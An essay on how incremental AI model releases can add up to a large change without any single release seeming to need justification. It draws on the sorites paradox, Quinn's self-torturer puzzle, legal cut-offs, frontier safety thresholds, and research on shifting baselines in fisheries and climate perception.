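# Incremental capability gains and the missing point of departure in AI development

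## How small steps can add up to a change that no one step makes

AI companies release their models in series, and each new model is usually a modest improvement on the last. Over several years, these improvements can add up to a very large change. This matters for how societies govern AI because people commonly expect those who depart from the status quo to justify doing so, and ask much less of those who continue it. The *point of departure* in a development is the step at which it stops being a continuation of the status quo and begins to need its own justification. In AI development, that step is hard to find. The developer of any one release can reasonably deny that this release is the one that needs justifying. If every such denial succeeds, nobody has to justify the change as a whole.

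Philosophers have debated since antiquity whether this form of reasoning is sound, mostly using heaps and bald men as examples. Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer is about a different question, whether someone can have good reason to take every next step. A third question is why people stop noticing slow change, which researchers discuss under the names *creeping normality* (accepting a large change because it arrives in small increments) and *shifting baselines* (reference points that move with recent experience).

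### From a heap of sand to a series of models

The puzzle probably goes back to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) its name comes from *soros*, the Greek for heap. A *sorites argument* is reasoning that because no single small step makes the difference, no number of such steps does. With sand it runs:

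1. One grain of sand does not make a heap.
2. For every number k, if k grains do not make a heap, then k + 1 grains do not make one either.
3. Therefore a million grains do not make a heap.

One grain is not a heap, so by the second premise, two grains are not a heap either. If two are not, then three are not, and after 999,999 such steps, it follows that a million grains are not a heap. Each step uses only modus ponens, the rule of logic that allows one to conclude "B" from "A" and "if A, then B".

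Consider a hypothetical series of AI models, M1 to Mn, in order of release. M1 is a familiar program, such as a spelling corrector, and Mn is far more capable than anything in use.

1. M1 needs no special justification.
2. For every k below n, if Mk needs none, neither does Mk+1, the model that comes right after it.
3. Therefore Mn needs none.

The derivation is the same, with n − 1 rounds instead of 999,999. Few people would dispute the premise about the spelling corrector, and hardly anyone doubts modus ponens, so the argument depends on the second line. This is the *tolerance premise*, which claims that one small step never changes whether a description applies. Nothing in the argument limits the number of steps. If each model could handle tasks a tenth longer than its predecessor could, the twenty-fifth would handle tasks almost ten times as long as the first, and the argument would apply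 to it just as well as to the second.

The same argument can also be run backwards. Suppose everyone agrees that Mn needs special justification because it could design and make a lethal pathogen without human help. A model very slightly less capable surely needs it too, and so does the one before that, and so on down to the spelling corrector. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes this point about heaps, where the backward version seems to prove that a single grain is a heap. Someone who uses the forward argument to approve the next model therefore has no good answer to an opponent who uses the backward one to condemn the first, and because this form of argument supports both verdicts equally well, it is not a reason for either.

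AI models fit the pattern less closely than grains of sand do. A sorites series needs a single ordering that decides whether the word applies, but AI capability is not one quantity. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls it "jagged", since leading systems do well at some hard tasks and fail at simpler ones. There are also only dozens of releases, compared with millions of grains in a heap, so each release is a much larger share of the total change and the tolerance premise is less secure. Finally, the paradox arises only if the description is false of the last member of the series. A person who thinks that no AI model will ever need special justification can accept the conclusion as true, but has to defend it with facts about what Mn can do, because the smallness of the steps does not support it.

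### Why the tolerance premise is hard to give up

The philosopher Crispin Wright's *On the Coherence of Vague Predicates* (1975) gives the classic account of why people believe the premise even though it leads to absurdity. It defines a description as tolerant when some positive amount of change is too small ever to affect whether the description applies. The description "child", for example, is tolerant because nobody passes from childhood to adolescence between one heartbeat and the next.

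Wright traces this tolerance to how people use words. It would be absurd to count grains to decide whether someone had obeyed an order to pour out a heap of sand. Words like "child" and "adult" matter more because rights and duties depend on them, and Wright thinks it irrational and unfair to base a large difference in duty on a marginal difference in maturity. "Needs special justification" resembles "adult" in this respect. A developer who must halt work on Mk+1 can point out that a rival's Mk is nearly identical and on sale without conditions. That complaint has some force, but it would have the same force wherever the line was drawn, which is a reason to doubt that it counts against any particular line.

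The problem also arises in perception. Wright describes a row of coloured patches running from red to orange, in which each patch looks exactly like its neighbours. If looks alone decide what is red, then every patch is red, including the orange ones. We can avoid this conclusion by using something more precise than the eye, but then we have to give up the idea that a thing's colour is simply how it looks. A similar trade-off seems to apply to AI models. People who judge new models by casual use will rarely notice a break with the past, but comparing a test score with one from several years ago can reveal a change that no user noticed between one release and the next.

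Wright argues against the idea that speakers follow rules of meaning that they can discover by reflecting on how they use and teach their words. If that idea were right, he says, the rules for many ordinary words would contradict one another, yet people use those words successfully every day. He does not conclude that the tolerance premise is true.

### Four replies

Graff (1997), in *The Phenomena of Vagueness*, gives the example of a man who weighs 100 pounds and is thin, and who by the tolerance premise remains thin after gaining 400 pounds, an ounce at a time. Philosophers commonly agree that the premise must be rejected, Graff observes, but rejecting it does not by itself solve the paradox. If it is false that every step preserves the description, then some step fails to preserve it, so there is a k such that Mk needs no special justification and Mk+1 does. That sounds like a sharp line,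 which vague words do not seem to have. The main replies differ over how to resolve this conflict.

Epistemicists accept that there is a sharp line but deny that anyone can know where it is. Timothy Williamson, the best-known defender of this view, holds that there is a grain whose removal turns a heap into a non-heap. He explains our ignorance by arguing that knowledge requires a margin for error, as he recalled in an interview, 3:16 AM's *Classical Investigations*. We know that a pile is a heap only if our judgement isn't right by luck, which requires that piles one grain smaller also be heaps. The last heap in the series fails this condition, so we can't know that it is a heap. Even the people who coin a word can't know exactly where it stops applying, as the philosopher Anna Mahtani, a critic of Williamson's defence, illustrates in LSE's *Thinking precisely about vagueness* (2014) with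 an invented use of "sprinkle" for small amounts of water. The view keeps ordinary logic intact, but it is hard to believe. Wright (1995), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, replies that its defenders must show that such cut-offs exist, as well as explain why they stay hidden. Epistemicism implies that it is useless to wait for someone to discover the exact model at which justification becomes due. Anyone who has to draw a line would be sensible to draw it early, where the models before it still clearly need no justification.

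On the supervaluationist view, the word's meaning is inexact, and there are several acceptable ways to make it exact. Suppose that M1 to M3 clearly need no special justification and M8 to M10 clearly do. An acceptable line can then fall after M3, M4, M5, M6 or M7. Wherever it falls, one step crosses it, so "some step crosses the line" is true on every acceptable reading and therefore simply true. "The step from M5 to M6 crosses the line" is true on only one of the five readings, so it is neither true nor false. The tolerance premise is therefore false, even though no particular step definitely crosses the line. Critics find it odd that "some step crosses the line" can be true when no instance of it is, and supervaluationists accept that oddity. A developer or legislature may choose any of the five positions without misusing the words, but having no line at all is not an option.

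Degree theorists hold that a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. In a common version, an "if … then" statement falls short of full truth by however much its second half is less true than its first. Suppose there are 21 models, and "needs no special justification" declines evenly from fully true of M1 to fully false of M21. Each step lowers its truth by 0.05, so each instance of the tolerance premise is 0.95 true, which is close enough to seem right. But the losses add up, and after 20 steps the conclusion is fully false. With a million grains of sand, the loss per step is about one millionth, which would explain why the premise seems so much more secure for sand than for models. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists several difficulties, including where the numbers come from and how to rank things that differ in more than one respect. Ranking is a real problem for today's models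 because their capabilities are so uneven. If the approach is right, it favours obligations that grow with capability over obligations that all begin at a single threshold, although each stage of a graduated scheme still needs its own threshold.

Contextualists think the boundary shifts with the comparison a speaker is making. In Diana Raffman's version, a speaker who considers two neighbours together always gives them the same verdict, and the switch comes between one pair and the next. The speaker then also applies the new verdict to items that had received the old one moments before. Each pair therefore seems to belong together, even though the verdict changes over the series. One objection is that this describes the psychology of someone going through a series but does not address the logical puzzle. For AI, the psychology may be the more useful part. Someone who only ever compares Mk+1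 with Mk will always find them alike, so seeing the accumulated change requires a *fixed baseline*, a reference point tied to a stated date, model or rate of progress, which later releases do not move.

None of these replies preserves the tolerance premise. A few philosophers accept the sorites argument and conclude that nothing is a heap and nobody is bald, but a developer who accepted the argument for AI models would have to accept those conclusions too.

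### A vague line and a missing one

The most common mistake in this area is to conclude that no step crosses the line because nobody can say which one does. Wright gives the example of two neighbouring states that agree there is a border between them but not where it runs. Their disagreement does not mean that a traveller who takes a single pace towards the other state always remains in the first. The example works as a warning against the mistake, although Wright raises it as a challenge to his own presentation of the paradox and thinks that anyone who accepts the view of language he is testing must reject it, since on that view tolerance is part of what the words mean.

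A line is vague when there are clear cases on both sides and unclear ones between, as with day and night. It is missing when there are no cases on the far side, or when nothing important changes along the way. Either could be true of AI development. Showing that capabilities grow gradually is not enough to show that the line is missing. One would have to argue that building even the most capable foreseeable model needs no more justification than building a spelling corrector.

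Someone may have to make a vague line exact. Williamson (2016) imagines a local council that charges a resident with dumping a heap of sand in a public place. The resident denies that it was a heap, so a large fine depends on a word that is usually precise enough. The law settles such cases by stipulating a cut-off, which often looks absurd when cases just on either side of it are compared. In *Louisville Gas Co. v. Coleman* (1928), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a Kentucky tax on recording mortgages that applied to loans running for five years or more, so a loan due in 60 months was taxed while an otherwise identical one due in 59 months was exempt. The majority struck the exemption down as arbitrary. Justice Holmes dissented, with three colleagues. He wrote that between extremes such as childhood and maturity "a line or point there must be", and that since no logic fixes it precisely,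 a court should accept the legislature's choice unless it is very wide of any reasonable mark. Justice Brandeis added a long list of similar cut-offs that the Court had upheld, including a fire inspection law that covered hotels with 50 rooms but not 49.

Holmes lost, but the majority accepted that the law could draw some lines. It would have allowed proportionately lower taxes on shorter loans. It objected to letting the length of a loan, which affected only the value of the privilege, decide whether a borrower paid for that privilege at all. Together, the two opinions suggest a reasonable test. A stipulated line can fall anywhere within the range of unclear cases, so long as some line is needed and the quantity it measures is relevant to the purpose. The fact that a person is much the same the day before turning 18 is therefore no objection to a voting age of 18, but a minimum height for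 voting would fail the test because height has nothing to do with readiness to vote.

On Raffman's later account, a competent speaker who considers ballerinas in order of decreasing age may stop calling them old at 33, 32, or 31½. Each stopping place is permissible, but none is binding on other speakers. Stipulation, as in a law or a published policy, makes one of these permissible places binding.

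### The status quo as a state and as a process

Stipulating a line settles when justification is required, but people also disagree about who must provide it before that point. The burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence is too thin to settle a question. With AI the evidence often is too thin, so the side that bears the burden will often lose for that reason alone. Bengio and colleagues describe this as an "evidence dilemma": because capabilities grow quickly while evidence about risks emerges slowly, policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait may leave society exposed.

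The usual rule of thumb is that whoever wants to depart from the status quo must justify doing so. In AI development, the status quo could be a state, namely the models in use today. Every release then departs from it slightly, and the developer owes a reason each time. This makes sense because people have experience with today's models, and some of the harm those models do has had time to appear, while nobody has that experience with the next model. Read strictly, however, the rule treats every update as a departure, including one that repairs a security flaw. A slight departure also seems to need only a slight justification. Twenty slight justifications, each comparing a model with its immediate predecessor, do not justify the total change from the first model to the last.

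The status quo could instead be a process, the continued release of better models. On this reading, a halt is a departure and an ordinary release is not. This is also a natural way to use the term. An economy that grows every year does not break with the status quo every year, and a government that proposed to hold growth at zero would have to explain why to its citizens. Firms, hospitals and laboratories plan on getting better models, and a halt would cause them definite losses. But people can be used to a process without knowing what it will produce. A river that rises an inch a day will eventually top the levee, even if it rises no faster that day than before. A sharp acceleration would still count as a departure on this reading, because a process has a pace, provided that someone had recorded the earlier pace.

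"Status quo" can reasonably be read either way, but it matters that people keep to the reading they started with. If "the models in use today" comes to mean whatever was in use last month, without anyone noting the change, the state moves with every release and becomes hard to tell from the process. The developer then appears to meet a burden at each step but never has to account for the combined change.

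### Thresholds set in advance

AI developers have adopted capability thresholds, which can interrupt a sorites argument. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer or regulator must do something different. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from an industry association, gives the example of an AI system that can provide clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. A *frontier safety framework* is a developer's published policy that links such thresholds to safeguards. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, though most such measures were still voluntary when they wrote.

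An *if-then commitment* links the threshold to the safeguard. The developer states beforehand that if a model reaches a certain capability, certain protections must be in place before the developer goes further, for instance by releasing the model or training a stronger one. If tests show that a model has reached that capability and the protections are not ready, the developer has to wait. In terms of the argument about M1 to Mn, the developer declares that the tolerance premise fails at a chosen level of ability, whichever model reaches it. Under the commitment, development needs no special defence below the threshold, but once a model reaches it, the developer has to show that the safeguards are good enough.

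Thresholds can also be based on compute or risk instead of capability. A compute threshold uses the amount of computation used in training, which is easy to measure but only loosely connected with danger, since better methods can produce a risky model with less compute. A risk threshold states directly how much harm, at what probability, is too much. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* calls this approach more principled but harder to evaluate reliably, and recommends that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then base decisions mainly on capability. Its example of a risk threshold is a rule that the likelihood of criminals using an AI system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points. Such a rule also has to specify a baseline, because a small enough step will always pass if the rise is measured from the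 previous model.

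## The self-torturer: a case where every next step is worth taking

Someone who rejects every sorites argument can still face a practical problem with the same structure, in which each step looks worth taking but the steps together lead to disaster. The standard example comes from the philosopher Warren Quinn's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990). Quinn designed it so that the person taking the steps knows from the start how the series ends.

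### The offer and the cycle

Voorhoeve and Binmore call this person Alice in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making* (2006). She permanently wears a device that passes an electric current through her body. Its dial runs from 0, where she feels no pain, to 1,000, where the pain is excruciating. Alice may first try out the settings for as long as she likes. She finds that she can tell distant settings apart but feels no difference in comfort between neighbouring ones. The dial then goes back to 0, and once a week she may turn it up by one setting and receive $10,000. She can never turn it down. Reaching 1,000 takes about 19 years and earns her $10 million.

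At setting 0, one turn of the dial brings Alice $10,000 and no discomfort that she can feel, so she seems to have good reason to take it. She gets the same offer, and has the same reason to accept, at every setting through 999. Quinn called this a "clear and repeatable reason" to turn the dial. Yet at setting 1,000 Alice would gladly give back all the money to return to 0, which the rules forbid.

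Alice prefers setting 1 to setting 0, 2 to 1, 3 to 2 and so on, up to 1,000 over 999, but she also prefers 0 to 1,000. Her preferences are *cyclic*, since following them leads through the whole series and back to the start. Standard rational choice theory rules this out because it requires preferences to be transitive, so someone who prefers B to A and C to B must also prefer C to A. Applying that rule 999 times to Alice's preferences between neighbouring settings gives a preference for 1,000 over 0, the opposite of what she prefers. No scale of value can represent her preferences either, because setting 1,000 would have to score both higher and lower than setting 0.

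Quinn believed that, under the standard theory, Alice should keep going. Voorhoeve and Binmore disagree because the theory counts cyclic preferences as irrational, which means she should reconsider them. That doesn't help much unless someone can identify the mistaken preference, and all of them look ordinary. Most people would take $10,000 for a change they can't feel, and most would refuse any sum for a lifetime of agony. Quinn saw the same pattern in everyday life, in a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013). One more bite of food won't make anyone look fatter, but very many bites will, and pleasurable moments of idleness can add up to a wasted life.

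### Whether each step is free

The claim that neighbouring settings always feel the same is the easiest part of the story to attack. Arntzenius and McCarthy, in *Self Torture and Group Beneficence* (1997), change the trial period. Each time Alice tries a setting, she describes it in words such as "slightly painful", and at the end she receives a record of how often she used each description. The first and last settings get very different descriptions, so the frequencies must change between some neighbours. Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2012), give the example of a person who calls one setting moderately painful 3.7 per cent of the time and the next setting moderately painful 4 per cent of the time. No single comparison would reveal that difference, but it is evidence that the higher setting hurts slightly more on average, and someone who cares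 about pain should count that against moving up.

Voorhoeve and Binmore find a contradiction in Quinn's description. If every setting felt exactly like the one before it, setting 1,000 would feel like setting 0, and it doesn't. They compare Alice with a meter that registers only whole kilovolts. The meter misses most small increases in voltage, but some small increase must change the reading from 0 to 1. Even if Alice's senses are just as limited, some turns of the dial must make a difference to her.

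Arithmetic also supports this conclusion. If the total pain outweighs the total money Alice receives, then the pain added by the average turn outweighs its $10,000, so at least some turns are not worth taking. This assumes that one can add pain and money on a single scale, which people who defend cyclic preferences may deny. In *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, Budolfson (2024) explains that, on this assumption, early turns leave Alice better off, late ones leave her worse off, and a best setting lies somewhere between.

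Elson's *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* (2016) gives a simple model of this. Each turn earns Alice money worth 5 units of value, while the pain at setting n subtracts roughly 1.333 to the power n units, an amount that grows by a third with every turn. The turn from 9 to 10 is worth taking because it adds only about 4.4 units of pain, but the turn from 10 to 11 adds about 5.9 and is not worth taking. By setting 16, Alice is worse off than if she had never begun.

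So at least some turns increase the pain, but a slightly altered puzzle remains. Suppose each turn hurts a little more than the last. Tenenbaum and Raffman, who raise the payment to $100,000, think it would still be quite ordinary to accept each offer and also to prefer poverty to agony. Arntzenius and McCarthy reply that money matters less to people who already have a lot of it, so even a slight increase in pain will eventually outweigh the payment. Tenenbaum and Raffman answer that this may happen too late to save Alice, and that the experimenters could delay it by paying more at each turn.

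### Choosing by similarity

Voorhoeve and Binmore trace the altered puzzle to a common shortcut. When two options differ in several respects, people often ignore the respects in which they are similar and decide by the rest. Suppose that at setting 10 Alice has $100,000 and an 18 per cent chance of feeling slight discomfort at any given moment, and that at setting 11 she has $110,000 and a 19 per cent chance. She ignores the chances because they look alike, and chooses setting 11 for the extra money. If she does this at every step, pain never affects her choice between adjacent settings, although it decides her choice between settings that are far apart.

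They adapt an example from the psychologist Amos Tversky to show how the shortcut produces a cycle. Three job applicants score 2, 3 and 4 for intelligence and 6, 4 and 2 for experience. An employer ignores one-point differences and goes by intelligence when two applicants differ by more than that on both scores. The employer prefers the first applicant to the second and the second to the third for their experience, but prefers the third to the first for intelligence. Tversky used choices with this pattern to get experimental subjects to choose in cycles systematically. When he pointed this out, they typically thought they had made a mistake somewhere.

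To avoid the mistake, Alice could compare each setting with a fixed baseline, setting 0, in an order that keeps similar settings apart. She might find that someone would have to pay her $60,000 to stay at 0 instead of moving to setting 11, and that she would pay up to $50,000 to avoid setting 749, despite the $7.49 million that comes with it. Setting 11 is then the better of the two. Her rankings can't form a cycle because each setting gets a single number. The method fails for settings very close to 0, where she would end up using the shortcut again, so for those she needs a more distant point of comparison.

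Budolfson describes a case that seems to count against any such ranking. Someone starts at the best setting, knows it is the best, and gets a single offer of one more turn for $10,000. Accepting can seem reasonable, even though by assumption the turn leaves the person worse off. This intuition is weak evidence, because the similarity shortcut would produce it whether or not accepting was a mistake.

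### Ruin without a ruinous step

Tenenbaum and Raffman put more trust in such intuitions. In one of their examples, Barry has chronic back pain, and researchers offer him $100,000 for an injection that will worsen it by an amount he can't detect. Repeated injections would eventually make the pain far worse, but the researchers want to give only one. Tenenbaum and Raffman argue that Barry may surely accept, even if his pain is already at a level where a self-torturer ought to have stopped. The standard theory has to treat the two choices alike, because the pain and the money at stake are the same.

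They explain the difference through *vague projects*, which are aims that take many actions and have no exact point of completion. A person writing a book can always read one more newspaper article and still finish the book, but if she gives in every time, she will never finish. Reading any single article isn't irrational, but the pattern is, because she has failed to take the means to something she wanted. Alice has two such projects, making enough money and living relatively free of pain, and rationality requires her to achieve both to an acceptable degree. It therefore permits her to refuse an offer in order to limit her pain, even when she would prefer at that moment to accept, but it does not tell her which offer to refuse. Portmore similarly argues in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?* that even if going up a setting always satisfies the self-torturer's preferences best, it isn't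 always what he ought to do.

The project view also covers cases with no hidden turning point. Suppose every cigarette carries an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of causing cancer. A thousand cigarettes would then bring the total risk to about 63 per cent. The hundredth cigarette is just as worth smoking as the first, so for someone with stable preferences the standard theory seems to allow only smoking every time or never smoking. Yet a person who smokes a few and then quits to limit the total risk seems sensible.

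Elson objects that the dial is a sorites series. Tenenbaum and Raffman had denied this because Alice is asking at each turn whether a little more pain is worth a little more money, not looking for the last bearable pain. Elson replies that "worth it" can be as vague as "heap". If so, "one more turn is always worth it" is another false tolerance premise, and the standard theory never implied that Alice should go all the way. On his view, there is a last worthwhile turn, even if nobody can say which it is. He calls this a *practical sorites* because Alice can't withhold judgement about an unclear case; she has to either turn the dial or leave it alone. His reply is persuasive for the dial, where the balance between pain and money changes along the way, but it is harder to see how it would help with the cigarettes, where the balance stays the same.

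### Choosing the stopping point in advance

Quinn's own answer leaves the cyclic preferences in place. He says Alice should look at the whole series before she starts, choose a reasonable stopping point and keep to it, even though the next setting will look better when she gets there. Quinn thought this revealed a "quasi-deontological" side of rationality, meaning that being rational is sometimes more like keeping a rule than working out what is best at the moment. The choice of stopping point is partly arbitrary. Elson writes in *Why long term climate choices are hard to make* (University of Reading, 2026) that he would take £50,000 for an occasional ache in his arm, and that £40,000 or £60,000 would be just as reasonable.

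An arbitrary stopping point is tempting to abandon. Suppose Alice plans to stop at 25 but goes on to 26 and stops there. Tenenbaum and Raffman ask what she has done wrong, since she has more money and her pain is still acceptable. The philosopher Michael Bratman holds that she should keep to a plan if she can expect to regret dropping it. He thinks she can expect that, because if she doesn't stop at 25, she has little reason to think she will stop anywhere short of 1,000. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that a rational person can expect to stop in time without a plan, just as people who browse the web before finishing a memo usually stop early enough without choosing a time in advance. They concede that Alice should keep to her plan if the only alternative is going all the way. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether the person can be relied on to stop without a plan. Bratman's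 prediction seems safer for someone who has already broken two resolutions to stop.

Budolfson doubts that Alice could choose the point wisely at the start. She can't learn from the trial period what it is like to live with a given pain for years, or how that compares with having more money than she has ever had. He advises her to keep going until she can tell that she has passed the best setting, and then stop. This works only if she notices soon enough. In Elson's model the best setting is 10, and if she notices only six turns later, at 16, she has already lost all her gains. A dial with finer steps would give her more turns to learn from, but that would help little if the pain took months to develop.

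A plan need not be rigid, however. Budolfson notes that Bratman's condition would plausibly let Alice move her stopping point if the pain turned out milder than she expected, because she would have learned something. But she already knew when she made the plan that the next step would be small, so that gives her no new reason to change it.

In *The Real Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Andreou (2015) considers it misleading to say that a series of rational choices leads the self-torturer to ruin. In *Choosing Well* (2023), which Budolfson discusses, she accepts that Alice's cyclic preferences are rational but adds that people also rank options in broad categories, such as terrible and fantastic. Alice can rationally stop at any setting in the best category, even though she will always prefer the next one up. It would be irrational for her to end up with a terrible outcome when much better ones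 were available.

The puzzle adds to the sorites argument by showing that Alice's stopping rule has to come from a plan for the series as a whole. She sees the whole series from the start and knows that she must stop somewhere, but neither that knowledge nor comparing adjacent settings gives her a reason to stop at 25 instead of 26. Tenenbaum and Raffman would say that she needs only the aim of a tolerable life and the sense to act on it in time. That requirement is looser than Quinn's, but it too depends on looking beyond the next turn. Their example of an amnesiac self-torturer supports this. At each stage he has forgotten the earlier offers and expects no more, and he does not seem irrational when he ends up in agony, whereas Alice would.

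### Environmental damage

Andreou and others have noticed that environmental damage has a similar structure. Elson's University of Reading article explains that every day people accept food, flights and air conditioning in return for tiny increases in greenhouse gases. The American philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argues that someone who drives a gas-guzzling car for fun does no meaningful harm, so global warming is not that driver's fault. Many people conclude that climate change is a problem for governments, but governments face the same temptation. If one medium-sized country taxes flights a little more, some people there may lose their jobs, and the effect on the climate will be negligible.

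The comparison is imperfect because Alice gets both the money and the pain, whereas much of the harm from a flight falls on other people, and a traveller may care too little about them. But the problem can arise without selfishness. A single government that controlled all the world's emissions and cared equally about everyone would still have to decide when to stop, and each further tonne would still look harmless. Elson notes that some emissions are currently essential, including those from anaesthetic gases, so the government could not stop at once either.

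Budolfson compares the self-torturer to the textbook case for a pollution tax, in which some pollution benefits society on balance and the tax encourages polluters to stop at the best level. The tax adds the small harm of each act to its price, so nobody has to turn down an offer that looks good. But the harm of a single act, such as one flight, is too small to detect, so someone has to estimate it from the damage that many flights do together.

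Governments can also agree on a target, such as limiting global warming to 2°C. Elson compares this to aiming for eight hours of sleep. There are good reasons for choosing roughly that number, but they are too imprecise to rule out going slightly over. He argues that people should keep to the target anyway, even when a sacrifice is painful and seems to achieve almost nothing by itself.

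## Fish stocks, weather and the Challenger shuttle: how the sense of normal moves

Alice, in Quinn's puzzle, always knows where her dial started. People living through a long run of small changes often don't know where it began, and those who do may never compare the present with the start. Creeping normality can arise in at least three ways: people may forget the start or never have known it, they may fail to notice a step as it happens, or they may notice the step and think it too small to contest. A written record helps people who have forgotten the start, but it does little for people who remember it and don't think the latest step is worth contesting.

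The American scientist Jared Diamond used the term in his book *Collapse* (2005) to explain how the people of Easter Island could have cut down their last tree. He suspected that the forest had vanished so slowly over decades that hardly anyone saw much difference from one year to the next. Researchers still argue about what happened to the trees.

The usual illustration of creeping normality is a frog that jumps out of hot water but stays in cool water as it slowly heats to boiling. Modern biologists mostly reject the story, and the behaviour of frogs is not evidence about people in any case. The German physiologist Friedrich Goltz found in 1869 that an intact frog tried to escape once the water reached 25°C, and that only a frog whose brain he had removed stayed where it was. Carl Fratscher reported in 1875 that frogs did stay and die when he heated the water far more slowly, by about 0.002°C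 a second. In a 2018 experiment, which used a dry container and somewhat faster heating than Fratscher's, all 15 normally hydrated bullfrogs climbed out.

### Forgetting where the series began

The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described the forgetting in a one-page essay, *Anecdotes and the Shifting Baseline Syndrome of Fisheries* (1995). He observed that his colleagues tended to treat the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as the natural state and to measure losses from there. The next generation started with smaller stocks, which became the new standard. Suppose a stock loses a fifth of its fish during each scientist's career. After four careers, 59 per cent of the original fish have gone, although each scientist has seen only a 20 per cent loss and could have reported it accurately.

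Pauly was describing his profession from experience and did not test the idea. Testing it is hard because an old fisherman who says there used to be more cod may be right or may be nostalgic. *Evidence for Shifting Baseline Syndrome in Conservation* (Papworth, Rist and colleagues, 2009) sets two conditions for showing a shifting baseline. The environment must really have changed, and the changes people report must be consistent with the biological data. If older or more experienced people then describe the past differently from younger ones, the likely cause is *generational amnesia*, in which knowledge of earlier conditions dies out because nobody passes it on. If people who lived through the change believe that things were always as they are now, they have *personal amnesia*. A survey about common birds in a Yorkshire village found signs of both.

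A larger study gave stronger support for generational amnesia. Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*, used online questionnaires to ask the British public about long-term changes in ten bird species. Each generation seemed to judge how common the birds were by a different standard, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020). Only a few participants had personal amnesia, meaning that they knew how common the birds were now but remembered no change. The researchers also asked how important it was to conserve the three most threatened species. For the house sparrow and the tree pipit, older people were more likely to know about the decline and to support action. The pattern did not hold for the third species, the cuckoo, and older people may care more about sparrows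 for reasons unrelated to memory.

Other results are less favourable to the theory. *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome* reports a test with six species in which experience had no significant effect on people's estimates of current, maximum or target numbers. A larger sample might have revealed an effect, but the researchers calculated that it would be too small to matter much in practice. They concluded that the syndrome may be a less serious threat to conservation management than first thought. Together, these studies make generational forgetting credible, but its size seems to vary a good deal with the species and the people surveyed.

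### How quickly unusual weather stops being remarkable

The sense of normal can also move within a few years, long before one generation replaces another. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) measured this in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, using 2.18 billion Twitter posts by 12.8 million people in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They counted the posts that contained weather words, assuming that people comment more on weather they find unusual. They compared each county's temperature in each week of the year with its 1981–1990 average for the same week.

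Since the 1980s, a given week of the year had warmed much more in some counties than in others, so people in some places were already used to a departure from the 1980s average that was new elsewhere. Moore and colleagues used these differences to estimate how repeated exposure changes the response. They adjusted for rain, humidity, cloud, the number of Twitter users, and lasting differences between counties, seasons and years.

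People posted more about temperatures that were unusual for the place and season. In cold conditions, a week 3°C colder than the 1980s average prompted extra posts at first, but no longer did after more than five years of such weeks. The increase in posts about unusual heat in humid places faded even faster, though that estimate is less precise. People therefore seem to judge the weather against what they experienced two to eight years earlier, giving the most weight to the period two to four years earlier.

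A moving baseline can hide a trend indefinitely. Suppose a place warms steadily by 0.05°C a year and people compare each year with the average of the years from two to eight years before. The middle of that period is five years back, so every year seems 0.25°C warmer than normal. This is still true in the eightieth year, when the place has warmed by 4°C. The impression would change only if the pace of warming changed. Moore and colleagues made a more realistic calculation with 40 climate simulations of a high-emissions future. Warming over this century was very large relative to 1981–2010, but only slightly above zero relative to the moving baseline, against which the weather would have seemed cooler than expected in an average of 26 per cent of years.

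To test whether people stop remarking on unusual temperatures because they have learned to live with them, the researchers measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures still made these posts more negative after five to ten years of exposure, long after people had stopped commenting on the temperatures. People seem to have come to see the weather as normal without finding it any less unpleasant.

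This is good evidence of what people find worth mentioning, but not of what they remember. Someone can stop posting about hot summers and still know that summers used to be cooler. In a preliminary analysis, however, belief in climate change was related to how far local temperatures departed from the moving baseline, even after allowing for warming since the 1980s. This suggests that the moving baseline is linked to more than what people talk about. Moore and colleagues add that their findings concern average temperatures and that people may get used to storms, floods or wildfires less easily.

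### Turning a slope into a yes or no

If people overlook a trend because each step is small, showing them the same trend in another form may help. The idea for one experiment that tried this came from Lake Carnegie in Princeton, New Jersey, where residents used to skate every winter and now rarely can. Grace Liu, then an undergraduate, interviewed long-term residents and searched old newspapers for records of the ice. She told Grist, an environmental news site, that people had noticed they skated less but didn't necessarily connect this with climate change.

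Liu, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, ran experiments with 799 people. Some saw a chart of a fictional town's winter temperatures, and others saw a chart of whether the town's lake had frozen each year. The researchers generated both sets of data with equally strong trends. Those who saw the lake chart rated the impact of climate change on the town 0.40 standard deviations higher (95 per cent confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average person in the lake group gave a higher rating than about 66 per cent of the temperature group. The lake group even thought that the temperature had changed more, although they had not seen any temperatures, the team writes in *Informing the Boiling Frog*. The effect persisted when the researchers drew a trend line through the temperatures, and when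 they used real records from American and European towns.

A follow-up with 398 people helps to explain the result. Each participant looked at one of the two kinds of chart, said whether they saw a sudden shift, and picked the year of the biggest change. Those shown yes-or-no data were more likely to see a shift, and they agreed more closely about when it happened. The underlying trend was gradual, so Liu and colleagues call the shift an "illusion".

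Yes-or-no markers can help someone looking for a point of departure, because they make people notice a slow change and give it roughly the same date, which a smooth curve does not. This is a reason to report whether an AI system can do a particular job without help, alongside its average score. But the markers work partly by suggesting a break that did not occur. Dubey argues that this doesn't deceive anyone, since both charts contain the same trend. That is fair as far as the data go, but a viewer could still wrongly conclude that the climate suddenly changed in 1995.

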